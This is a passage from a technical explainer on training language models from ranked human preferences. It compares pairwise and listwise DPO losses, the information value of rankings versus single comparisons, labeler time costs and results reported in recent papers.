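B loses the first choice and wins the second, so the two pushes on it nearly cancel. In the pairwise loss, they cancel exactly, because B is equally far from A and C. C loses both choices, and the listwise loss pushes C down slightly harder than it pushes A up.

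The listwise loss gives the log probability of each choice the same weight, however late the choice comes in the ranking. The pairwise loss favours the top of the list, because the best of nine answers wins eight pairs and the eighth-best wins only one. At the start of training, the best answer therefore gets eight times as much upward push from its wins as the eighth-best does. In the listwise loss, the first choice pushes its winner up by 0.89 and the last choice by 0.50, a ratio of less than two. The listwise loss therefore puts relatively more weight than the pairwise loss on the order of the worst answers, which is useful only if labelers order them with care.

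Neither loss controls the overall probability of the answers in the data. In an example adapted from Asadi and colleagues, the starting model gives the preferred answer with probability 0.02 and the other with 0.01, β is 1, and the target odds are 10 to 1 for the preferred answer. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives the preferred answer 20 times as often as the other. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.004 and 0.0002, which make the preferred answer a fifth as likely as it was at the start. Lambert shows a training run on a billion-parameter model in which the preferred answer's probability can drift down even as the gap between the implicit rewards widens.

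A ranking of K answers fixes K − 1 ratios between their probabilities, so it also lets all K probabilities rise or fall together. When they fall, the lost probability goes to answers outside the data. This isn't always harmful, since Asadi and colleagues observed that raising the preferred answer's probability did not always produce the best final model.

### What Rafailov and colleagues tested

The main text of the DPO paper describes an algorithm that samples two answers per prompt and asks people which they prefer. The ranking loss appears in an appendix, without experiments. The summarization and dialogue experiments used existing datasets of human pairwise comparisons. In a third experiment, on writing positive film reviews, the researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and compared them with a sentiment classifier. The classifier's scores were enough to rank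 all four, but the researchers split each set into six pairs, for a total of 150,000.

The paper's results are therefore evidence for DPO on pairs. In the summarization experiment, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time according to GPT-4, compared with 57% for conventional RLHF at its best setting. The derivation shows that a ranking version exists, but not that it would perform as well as the pairwise one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, later revised to cover work up to September 2025) still describes pairwise data as standard and listwise feedback as one of the alternatives.

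### Turning a ranking into pairs

A developer who uses a pairwise DPO loss to train on rankings has to decide which pairs to keep. The last column of the table below gives the reward gaps that a Bradley-Terry model would estimate from unlimited Plackett-Luce rankings of three answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The true gap between each answer and the next is 1.

| Pairs kept | Number of pairs from four answers | What the developer discards | Estimated gaps, A to B and B to C |
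|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 6 | The fact that the pairs came from one ranking | 1 and 1 |
| Best against a random other | 1 | The order of the other three, and two of the best answer's wins | 1 and 1 |
| Best against worst | 1 | Both middle answers | 1.81 and 1.19 |

Keeping all pairs preserves the whole order, but *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) notes that the loss then ignores the dependence between pairs from the same ranking. Rafailov and colleagues' published code takes a list of answers and a separate list of pairs, so it can save computation as InstructGPT does by grouping pairs.

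Adding more pairs from the same prompts may not help, however. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets. DPO on 325 pairs built from 65 prompts gave no gain over supervised fine-tuning, while two smaller sets, with 97 and 65 pairs, gave slight gains. The study suggests that the model saw the same prompts too often with only slightly different rejected texts. All the differences were under 0.3 points on a 100-point measure of text overlap, so this is weak evidence.

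According to Asadi and colleagues, the widely used dataset UltraFeedback-Binarized pairs the best answer to each prompt with a random other. GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring answer was paired with one of the remaining three. This pairing discards most of the ranking but does not distort the reward gaps. A is chosen first with probability 0.665 and B with probability 0.245, a ratio of e¹, which matches their reward gap of 1.

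Keeping only the best and worst answers exaggerates the reward gaps. A and C form the pair only when the order is A, B, C (probability 0.486) or C, B, A (probability 0.024). Among these pairs, A beats C about 20 times as often as C beats A, which implies a reward gap of 3 when the true gap is 2. When A and C finish close together, B tends to come first or last, so that comparison is dropped. In DPO, the exaggerated gaps make the policy drift further from the starting model than the developer intended when choosing β.

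*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) gives the general rule for Plackett-Luce rankings. To recover the true rewards as the data grow, a developer should compare the answer in a given position with every answer below it and give all those comparisons equal weight. Different positions can have different weights, including zero. Training on all pairs follows this rule, and training on the best answer against a random other answer follows it on average. Training only on the best answer against the worst breaks the rule when there are three or more answers.

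Pairing the best answer with the worst is nonetheless common when a model scores the answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) sampled four answers per prompt, had another language model score them, and trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. It dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the policy from learning to prefer a particular length. Zhao and Xia's result is less relevant here because it assumes that rankings vary randomly according to Plackett-Luce, while a fixed scoring model can give the same order every time.

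In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to score 5 to 200 answers per prompt, then trained four language models on the best and worst of them. Sampling more answers did not steadily improve the results and often made them worse. Of 21 ways to choose the pair from 200 answers, the best in most cases was to pair an answer about two standard deviations above the mean score with one about two below it. For one Llama model, this gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about 3 percentage points higher than the usual method. Pairing two good answers, at two and one standard deviations above the mean, gave only 34.6%.

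The worst of 200 answers therefore seems too extreme to be a useful contrast, unlike the worst of five. The researchers recommend rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random answers and preferring the highest-scoring of all those sampled. With only five answers, this means pairing the best answer with the worst, so their results give little reason to avoid that pairing for the short lists that people usually rank.

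## How much does a ranking tell compared with single comparisons?

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but it gives less information than 36 separate comparisons because some pairs follow from others. Once a labeler has put A above B and B above C, A must be above C. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking of nine equally good answers gives about as much information as 12 independent comparisons, and a ranking of four gives about as much as 3.8. These figures come from the model's formula, not from measurements of real labelers.

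### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how precisely the rewards can be estimated from a reply. It is the average squared slope of the reply's log-probability as the reward changes. For a comparison of two answers, the information about their reward gap is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the labeler prefers the first. Information adds over independent replies, and the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

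If two answers are equally good, P is 0.5 and each comparison provides 0.25 units of information about the gap, so a hundred comparisons provide 25 units and give a standard error of 0.2. If the gap is 5, each comparison provides only 0.007 units, because almost every labeler picks the same answer whether the true gap is 4, 5 or 6.

### The value of a ranking

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, so we can add up the information from each choice. When a labeler chooses among m equally good answers, each answer has a 1/m chance of being picked. The information about one answer's reward, with the other rewards held fixed, is (1/m)(1 − 1/m). Adding this up over the m answers gives 1 − 1/m. A pairwise comparison therefore scores 1/2 on this scale. A full ranking includes a choice among K answers, then K − 1, and so on down to 2, which gives

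$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)=K-H_K,\qquad H_K=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K$$

Dividing this by 1/2 converts it to comparisons, so a ranking of K equally good answers is worth 2(K − H_K) independent comparisons. For K = 2 the formula gives 1, since ranking two answers is a single comparison. Naming only the best of K answers involves just the first choice of the ranking, so it is worth 2(K − 1)/K comparisons, which is always less than 2.

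| Answers shown | Pairs in the ranking | Comparisons a full ranking is worth | Comparisons a best-only reply is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 1.8 |

Because equally good answers are interchangeable, these ratios apply to the estimate of every gap, provided the single comparisons are spread evenly over the same pairs. For example, 100 rankings of four answers estimate each gap with a standard error of 0.18, as do 383 single comparisons spread evenly over the six pairs.

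Longer rankings also improve the estimate of each gap. If 100 labelers compare only A and B, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.20. If they rank A and B along with seven other equally good answers, it falls to 0.16, because they also compare both A and B with the same seven answers. These rankings also give equally precise estimates of the other 35 gaps.

The ratios change when the answers differ in quality. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a ranking scores 0.84 on the scale above and a randomly chosen comparison scores 0.33 on average. The ranking is worth about 2.5 comparisons instead of 2.3, although both provide less information than they would for equally good answers.

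A developer training a reward model also has to consider how many prompts the labels cover. Nine answers to one prompt have only eight independent differences in reward, since the rest follow by addition. Twelve single comparisons could cover 12 different prompts and train the reward model on a wider range of requests.

### Naming only the best answer

Showing people more answers helps little if they name only the best one. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, studied an algorithm that looks for a nearly best item among n. In each round it shows k items and sees which one wins. An item counts as nearly best if it would beat the true best item with a probability above 1/2 − ε. The algorithm has to find such an item with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of rounds it needs is of order

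$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The order of growth of this number does not depend on k. It is the same whether 50 items are shown at a time or two, because competition among the items offsets the benefit of testing more of them at once. The Fisher calculation leads to the same conclusion, since a reply that names only the best item always gives less information than two comparisons.

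Saha and Gopalan show that when people rank the top m items instead of picking only the best, the number of rounds falls by a factor of about m. With nine equally good answers, picking the best gives as much information as 1.8 single comparisons, ranking the top two gives as much as 3.5, and ranking the top three gives as much as 5.2, so the second and third positions each add nearly as much as the first.

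Best-only replies are even less useful for putting all the answers in order. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies a class of feedback models that includes Plackett-Luce. In these models, a person adds random noise to each item's reward and ranks the totals. The paper's algorithm must find an order in which two items can be the wrong way round only if their rewards are less than ε apart. With full rankings, the number of replies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. With best-only replies, the algorithm is limited by how often the least popular item wins.

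Suppose labelers are asked to pick the best of nine answers whose rewards are spaced 0.5 apart. Under Plackett-Luce, they would pick the worst answer about once in 137 questions and the second-worst about once in 83. Learning which of those two is worse would therefore take a great many questions, although every full ranking compares them directly.

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found a similar advantage for rankings in simulated driving and a lunar lander game. An algorithm chose 25 questions, each with three or five options. Learning from rankings worked significantly better than learning from the preferred option alone, and ranking three options did as well as choosing the best of five. The formula predicts that ranking three would do better (2.3 comparisons, against 1.6 for choosing the best of five), but it assumes equal rewards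 and doesn't account for how the algorithm chose its questions.

### What is lost by splitting a ranking into pairs

InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs before training. Zhu and colleagues compared this approach with maximizing the full Plackett-Luce likelihood when the reward is a linear function of d features. For a language model, the features could be the outputs of a pretrained network with its last layer removed, and training would adjust only the weights on these features.

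With either method, the error shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of rankings, but only for differences between answers that the data cover. If no labeler compares a polite answer with a rude one, more rankings won't reveal the weight on politeness.

With enough data, fitting the likelihood of the full ranking gives a more precise estimate than splitting the ranking into pairs. In simulations with three random features and between 10 and 500 rankings, Zhu and colleagues found that the full likelihood had a smaller error, and that the difference was larger for K = 9 than for K = 4.

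For equally good answers, we can calculate how much precision is lost. The slope of the pairwise loss then depends only on how many other answers each answer beats. That number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to K − 1, so its variance is (K² − 1)/12. Working through the standard variance formula for such estimators, a ranking split into pairs is worth

$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$$

independent comparisons. This is 3.6 for four answers and 10.8 for nine, compared with 3.8 and 12.3 for the full likelihood. Splitting therefore loses about 6% of the information for four answers and 12% for nine, and the loss can't exceed 25% however long the ranking is.

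The larger risk is that an analyst will treat the 36 pairs from each ranking of nine as independent and so be overconfident. The pairs carry only as much information as 10.8 independent comparisons, so the reported standard errors will be too small by a factor of about 1.8. This matters to a developer who uses the standard errors to decide whether to collect more data, but not to one who only needs a reward model's scores.

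### When a good estimate gives a bad policy

More precise reward estimates don't guarantee a better policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible answers where, for any number of comparisons above one, choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward yields on average at least 0.1 less reward than the best answer.

This can happen because the policy chooses the answer with the highest estimated reward, and that estimate may be high only by chance. Suppose labelers compare A with B 999 times, but compare B with a third answer, C, only once. C's true reward is 1 lower than B's, so C has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If C wins, maximum likelihood raises its estimated reward to whatever limit the analyst has set, and the policy chooses C. Another thousand comparisons of A and B would not correct the mistake.

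Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic estimate. The algorithm finds all the reward weights reasonably consistent with the data, scores each policy using the least favourable of these weights, and picks the policy with the highest score. C would lose under this rule because one comparison leaves a wide range of plausible rewards for it. In their example, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They argue that the drift penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose.

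K-way rankings can fail in the same way. Ranking nine answers instead of two helps if the extra answers resemble those the policy might give, but it adds little protection if all nine are nearly identical.

### How many questions do rankings save?

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) studies how to use human preferences with algorithms designed for numerical rewards. Its method keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers people have given so far. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for some behaviour, the method checks whether these functions roughly agree. If they do, it supplies a reward without asking anyone. Otherwise, it asks people to compare the behaviour with a fixed baseline many times and estimates the reward from the share of wins.

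Rankings can reduce the number of these questions roughly in proportion to K. Under Plackett-Luce, comparisons within a ranking are independent if they have no items in common. So a person could rank four copies of the behaviour and four copies of the baseline, and that one ranking would give the algorithm four independent comparisons. Increasing K stops reducing the number of questions once a single ranking supplies all the repetitions the method needs.

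Wang and colleagues warn that this benefit "might be an artifact of the PL model". If the behaviour's reward is 1 higher than the baseline's, the model gives only a 29% chance that all four comparisons favour the behaviour. A real person would notice that the copies are identical and rank all four on the same side, so the ranking would contain one comparison repeated four times.

Similar doubts apply to the figures of 3.8 and 12.3, which also assume that the randomness in each choice is independent. A labeler who likes long answers applies that preference to all 36 pairs in a ranking of nine. Twelve comparisons by 12 different people would average over their preferences and so be more useful for estimating what labelers as a group prefer.

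### Why some error bounds grow with K

Some theoretical error bounds grow with the length of the ranking, which seems to suggest that longer rankings make learning worse. Zhu and colleagues' bound for the full likelihood has a factor of K⁴ inside a square root, which makes the guaranteed error about 20 times larger for K = 9 than for K = 2. Thekumparampil and colleagues also have a factor of K⁴ in their bound on the squared error, but they report that larger K reduced the number of questions needed in their experiments.

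These results don't conflict, because the actual error can fall while an upper bound on it rises. Zhu and colleagues call their bound "likely to be loose" in its dependence on K. Their bound for split pairs has no K⁴ factor, so splitting would look better if we compared only the bounds, even though they prove that the full likelihood is more precise with enough data.

The proof by Thekumparampil and colleagues shows one way in which the benefit of longer rankings gets lost. It relies on a guaranteed minimum amount of information from each ranking, and assigns each pair a weight of

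$$\frac{e^{-4}}{2K(K-1)}$$

A ranking has K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the total is the same for every K. On a scale where a comparison of two equally good answers scores 0.5, the proof's minimum is 0.009 for any ranking, whether it contains two answers or nine. A ranking of nine equally good answers scores 6.2. Part of the difference arises because the minimum must also hold for very unequal rewards. But since the minimum doesn't increase with K, the proof cannot show that longer rankings help.

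The choice of error measure can also make a bound grow. Thekumparampil and colleagues build on an earlier bound by Mukherjee and colleagues, which covers the sum of squared errors over all pairs in a list and grows with K⁶. A list of nine has 36 pairs and a list of two has one, so the sum would be larger for the longer list even if every gap were estimated equally well.

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a bound that improves with longer rankings. In each of T rounds, their algorithm receives a random prompt and chooses up to K answers for a person to rank. It starts with the pair it is most uncertain about, then adds answers as long as the average uncertainty of the set does not fall. If every set contains K answers, the final policy's shortfall in reward is at most of order

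$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{TK}}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from two answers to nine therefore reduces the number of rounds needed for the same guarantee by a factor of 4.5. Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than order d/(K√T), which leaves room for a saving of up to about 20 times. These are rates of growth with unknown constants, so neither figure predicts what a developer would save in practice.

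Lee and colleagues report that splitting rankings into pairs worked better in their experiments than the full Plackett-Luce loss. This is compatible with the result on precision by Zhu and colleagues, who compared exact estimates from the same large dataset. Lee and colleagues' algorithm updates its estimate after each reply and chooses which questions to ask. To choose questions, it has to approximate an average over possible rankings with the full loss, but it can calculate the uncertainty exactly with pairs.

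### Information per minute of labeler time

All these results are based on the number of questions asked, but ranking nine answers takes much longer than comparing two. When the answers are equally good, ranking four is a better use of time than comparing two only if it takes less than 3.8 times as long. For nine answers, the limit is 12.3 times.

The result depends on whether labelers spend more time reading or deciding. Suppose a labeler needs 20 seconds to read a prompt and 30 seconds to read each answer. To rank the answers, the labeler compares each new one with the middle answer in the list sorted so far, then with the middle answer in the remaining half, and so on. This takes up to 5 decisions for four answers and 21 for nine. Finding only the best answer takes 3 decisions for four answers and 8 for nine. The table shows how many independent comparisons an hour of work would be worth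 if each ranking took the maximum number of decisions.

| Task | If each decision takes 10 seconds | If each decision takes 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Compare 2 answers | 40 | 26 |
| Rank 4 answers | 73 | 31 |
| Rank 9 answers | 89 | 29 |
| Name the best of 4 | 32 | 17 |
| Name the best of 9 | 17 | 8 |

Rankings are about twice as productive as single comparisons when decisions are quick, because they save rereading, but most of this advantage disappears when decisions are slow. A labeler might need a minute to weigh two long proofs with different errors even after reading both, and ranking nine proofs could require 21 such judgments.

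Naming the best of four is worse than a simple comparison in both columns, but long prompts can reverse this. With 10-second decisions, naming the best of four becomes the better use of time once the prompt takes more than 90 seconds to read. This supports Ziegler and colleagues' choice to show four options for each text, at least when the text was long.

The times in the table are assumptions, and published figures give only a rough idea of the real ones. Christiano and colleagues reported how long it took to compare two clips, but that doesn't show how much time a third clip would add. Developers of a new dataset could find the real times for their own prompts by timing a few labelers on both tasks.

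Accuracy matters as well as speed, because even a small drop in accuracy can remove much of a ranking's information. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options. Suppose a labeler picks the better of two answers 73% of the time when they are shown alone, but only 69% of the time when they are part of a list of nine. This is equivalent to shrinking every reward gap by a fifth, which reduces the information by 36%. The ranking of nine is then worth 7.9 comparisons instead of 12.3. If each decision takes 10 seconds, an hour of ranking nine answers at a time would be worth 57 comparisons. Ranking four at a time would then be better, provided accuracy did not fall on the shorter lists.

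## Does training on whole rankings produce better models?

Training on whole rankings has so far given little or no improvement over training on all the pairs from the same rankings. Some papers report larger gains, but their listwise models were usually trained on more answers per prompt than the pairwise models they beat.

A model trained on rankings can do better because it sees more answers to each prompt, because it learns more from the same answers with a listwise loss, or because a better judge ranked the answers. To show that the loss caused the improvement, an experiment has to keep both the answers and the judge fixed.

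### Listwise losses

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced RRHF, which penalizes a model when the probabilities it gives to the answers disagree with their ranking. In 2024, Song and colleagues introduced PRO, which uses a Plackett-Luce loss, and Liu and colleagues introduced LiPO, which uses losses from learning to rank, the field that studies how to order search results.

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, keep DPO's implicit reward but allow other feedback models. Their framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), also accepts partial orders, such as the top two of five answers. With Plackett-Luce, the loss for a top-two order is the first two terms of DPO's ranking loss. They also use a Mallows-type model, which assumes that each prompt has one central order, τ₀, and that other orders become less likely the further they are from it:

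$$P(\tau)\propto\phi^{\,d(\tau,\tau_0)}$$

Here d measures the distance between two orders, and φ, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when labelers disagree more. In Tang and Feng's version, the chance that a labeler picks an answer as the best is multiplied by φ with each step down the central order. If φ is 0.5, labelers pick the best of three answers 57% of the time, the middle one 29% and the worst 14%. With two answers, they pick the better one 67% of the time, whether it is slightly better or far better. Under Bradley-Terry, that chance grows with the difference between the two answers' rewards.

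The exact Mallows loss counts mistakes, which provides no gradient for training, so Tang and Feng replace the count with a smooth curve. For a pair, the smoothed loss is proportional to σ(s_l − s_w), where s_w and s_l are the implicit rewards of the preferred answer and the rejected one. Leaving aside a weight for each prompt, its gradient is half the size of DPO's when the two rewards are equal, and about a twentieth the size when the preferred answer's reward is lower by 3. Labels that strongly contradict the policy therefore have little effect on training, which helps when those labels are wrong but slows learning when they are correct.

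Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, treat training as a way to separate two distributions of answers, one weighted towards high ranks and the other towards low ranks. An f-divergence measures how different two distributions are, and each choice of f-divergence gives a different loss. The researchers call the family f-RPO. For five answers and a divergence called total variation, their weights work out to

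$$\mathcal{L}=-\tfrac12\big[0.40\,\sigma(s_1)+0.26\,\sigma(s_2)+0.07\,\sigma(s_3)-0.19\,\sigma(s_4)-0.54\,\sigma(s_5)\big]$$

Training pushes up the probabilities of the top three answers, the third only slightly, and pushes down those of the bottom two. The loss uses each answer's implicit reward on its own instead of the differences between rewards, so unlike the Plackett-Luce loss, it changes if all five answers become less likely by the same factor.

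Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, try to protect training from incorrect rankings. Their loss combines the Plackett-Luce loss for the observed order with the loss for the worst possible order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}(\tau_{\text{observed}})+\rho\,\max_{\tau}\mathcal{L}(\tau)$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the order with the highest loss always runs from the lowest implicit reward to the highest, which avoids the slow work of checking every order. If the implicit rewards are 2, 1 and 0 in the labeler's order, the ordinary loss is 0.72 and the loss for the reversed order is 3.72. With ρ = 0.05, the combined loss is 0.87.

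The extra term discourages overconfidence. On a single pair, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards widens, but the robust loss with ρ = 0.05 is lowest at a gap of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

### The same answers with a different loss

Haldar and colleagues compared DPO's pairwise and Plackett-Luce losses on the same rankings. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and collected five answers to each from models of different sizes. The Skywork reward model scored the answers, and the researchers dropped any ranking in which two neighbouring scores were less than 0.5 apart. This left 1,675 training prompts. Each update used either 16 rankings or 160 pairs, the number of pairs in 16 rankings of five answers.

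To test the trained models, the researchers ranked the answers to 369 other prompts by the average log-probability each model gave to their tokens. They compared this ranking with Skywork's using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Model | Before training | DPO on pairs | Plackett-Luce DPO | f-RPO, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
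| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.043 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.129 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.439 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.486 |

The Plackett-Luce loss improved the correlation by 0.005 to 0.014 compared with training on pairs. For the 1.5B model, the difference is no larger than the noise between training runs. The Plackett-Luce model also predicts a small gain. By the Fisher information formulas, a ranking of five equally good answers gives as much information as 5.4 independent comparisons with the full likelihood, and 5.0 when split into pairs.

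f-RPO improved the correlation more. We can't tell how much of this came from using whole rankings, because the researchers did not also train f-RPO on the separate pairs. They tested the quality of new answers as well, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Across four models, the judge preferred answers from the total-variation version of f-RPO to those of the untrained model 55% to 95% of the time, compared with 49% to 69% for Plackett-Luce DPO. Pairwise DPO was not part of this test, so it doesn't show whether rankings lead to better answers than pairs do.

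Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) made a similar comparison in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, using a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. The AI model GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five pictures of the scene by how close the task was to completion. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings with either the Plackett-Luce loss or the Bradley-Terry loss on all the pairs, and then trained the arm on the learned reward. Both versions used the same number of ranking requests. The table shows how often the trained arm succeeded, averaged over five runs.

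| Task | Pictures ranked | Plackett-Luce | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| Open drawer | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| Open drawer | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Close door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| Close door | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| Close door | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Press button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| Press button | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| Press button | 5 | 26% | 7% |

The all-pairs loss did better than Plackett-Luce in six of the nine comparisons, with an average success rate of 54% against 52%. None of the differences was statistically significant after Katkuri and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, but with only five runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a real difference of 10 or even 20 percentage points. Asking the judge to compare two pictures at a time, with the same number of requests, gave an average of 55%, so longer rankings brought no clear benefit in this experiment.

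In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) ranked captions without a judge. They started with an accurate description of a video and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet add one error at a time, so each caption was worse than the one before. They then trained two small models, PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to describe videos. For each model, they trained one version on the whole order with Plackett-Luce DPO and another on the same captions, using only the fact that the first was better than the rest.

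On two sets of test videos, Claude scored the new descriptions from 1 to 10 for relevance, descriptiveness, order of events and fluency. Models trained on the whole order scored 0 to 0.13 points higher than models trained only on which caption was best. They also scored 0.02 to 0.15 points higher than models trained with pairwise DPO on just the first two captions. These gains were fairly consistent but small, even though the order contained no labeling noise.

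### Where larger gains come from

Tang and Feng report larger gains. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the UltraFeedback prompts. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a Skywork reward model ranked them. They tested the trained models on two sets of prompts, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled win rate.

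| Training data and loss | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 mini as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-5 mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst, DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| Best against worst, Mallows | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| Best of five, Plackett-Luce | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Top two of five, Plackett-Luce | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 24.9% |
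| Best of five, Mallows | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% | 25.4% |
| Top two of five, Mallows | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% |
| All five in order, Mallows | 51.1% | 39.9% | 37.4% | not reported |
| Pairs from the top-two order, DPO | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | not reported |

Tang and Feng's headline gain on AlpacaEval is 19.5 percentage points over a method called IPO. They compare against IPO because they count DPO as a special case of their own framework. The gain over DPO is 12.8 points. Switching from the DPO loss to the Mallows loss accounts for 8.5 of these, with the model still trained only on the same best and worst answers. Training on which of five answers is best adds 2.5 points, and also training on which is second best adds 1.8. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the last two gains could be noise.

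Training on the full order of five answers gave a win rate of 51.1%, about the same as training on only the best answer. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower positions are harder to judge and so add noise. With the Plackett-Luce loss, even adding just the second-best answer didn't improve results on AlpacaEval.

The advantage over DPO also depends on how the answers are scored. It shrinks from 12.8 points to 0.7 on the length-controlled measure, which suggests that much of it came from longer answers. On Arena-Hard, the advantage is 4.6 points with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and disappears with GPT-5 mini.

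Tang and Feng also tested the top-two Mallows loss on two other models. For Gemma-2-9B, the AlpacaEval win rate was 3.7 points higher than DPO's, but the length-controlled win rate was 2.4 points lower. For Mistral-7B, the win rate was 17.7 points higher and the length-controlled win rate 6.3 points higher, while the Arena-Hard score was almost the same as DPO's. The Mistral result is the best evidence in the paper for a gain that isn't only due to length, but the comparison with DPO changes the loss and also increases the number of answers per prompt.

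Knowing the top two of five answers gives seven pairs. In the last row of the table, DPO on these pairs did worse than DPO on one pair. This is more likely due to overfitting than to serious harm from splitting a ranking into pairs. InstructGPT's developers also saw overfitting when they shuffled pairs from the same ranking. Training on the seven pairs took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 for the top-two Plackett-Luce loss, so the pairs were probably processed separately. Haldar and colleagues kept the number of updates equal and found almost no difference between the losses.

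Wu and colleagues tested longer lists of answers that the policy generated during training and a reward model ranked. Without the robust term, going from two answers per prompt to four did not clearly help. GPT-4 chose Qwen3-0.6B's answer over the dataset's preferred answer 7.8% of the time after training with two answers per prompt and 5.9% after training with four. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 25.0% and 23.8%.

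The robust term improved these figures almost as much for pairs as for longer lists. With the best ρ for each, Qwen3-8B won 27.7% of comparisons after training on pairs and 28.9% after training on lists of four. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 10.2% and 10.5%.

### How much the quality of the order matters

Wu and colleagues also trained on fixed rankings of four answers from UltraFeedback, and corrupted some of them. They either swapped the two neighbouring answers with the closest scores or moved a lower-ranked answer to first place. The table compares pairwise DPO, Plackett-Luce DPO and the robust version with ρ = 0.05 when they corrupted every training ranking. Each model is scored on uncorrupted test rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs it puts in the right order minus the share it gets wrong.

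| Model | Training rankings | DPO on pairs | Plackett-Luce | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Uncorrupted | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Closest neighbours swapped | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Wrong answer first | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-8B | Uncorrupted | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-8B | Closest neighbours swapped | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Qwen3-8B | Wrong answer first | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

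On uncorrupted rankings, Plackett-Luce beat pairwise DPO for the larger model but not for the smaller one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the pairwise version was trained on only one preferred and one rejected answer per prompt, while the listwise versions used all four.

The effect of corruption is easier to interpret, because only the order of the answers changes while the prompts, the answers and the loss stay the same. Putting the wrong answer first lowered the 8B model's τ by 0.26 with the Plackett-Luce loss, whereas the gap between pairs and Plackett-Luce on clean data was 0.05. A judge that often picks the wrong winner can therefore hurt the model far more than the choice of loss. However, this corruption is extreme, because a real judge would not get the winner wrong every time.

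None of these papers compares training on rankings from two real judges while keeping the answers and the loss the same. The nearest evidence is a preliminary test by Katkuri and colleagues, in which the robot never succeeded at reaching for a target when a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was the judge. The main experiment used three other tasks, so we can't compare the success rates directly. But a developer who switches from pairs to rankings and to a stronger judge at the same time should not credit the rankings with the whole improvement.

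### Do trained models learn the ranking?

A model can produce better answers without learning to rank the answers in its training data. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) measured how often a range of public models trained with RLHF or DPO gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most did so less than 60% of the time on common preference datasets.

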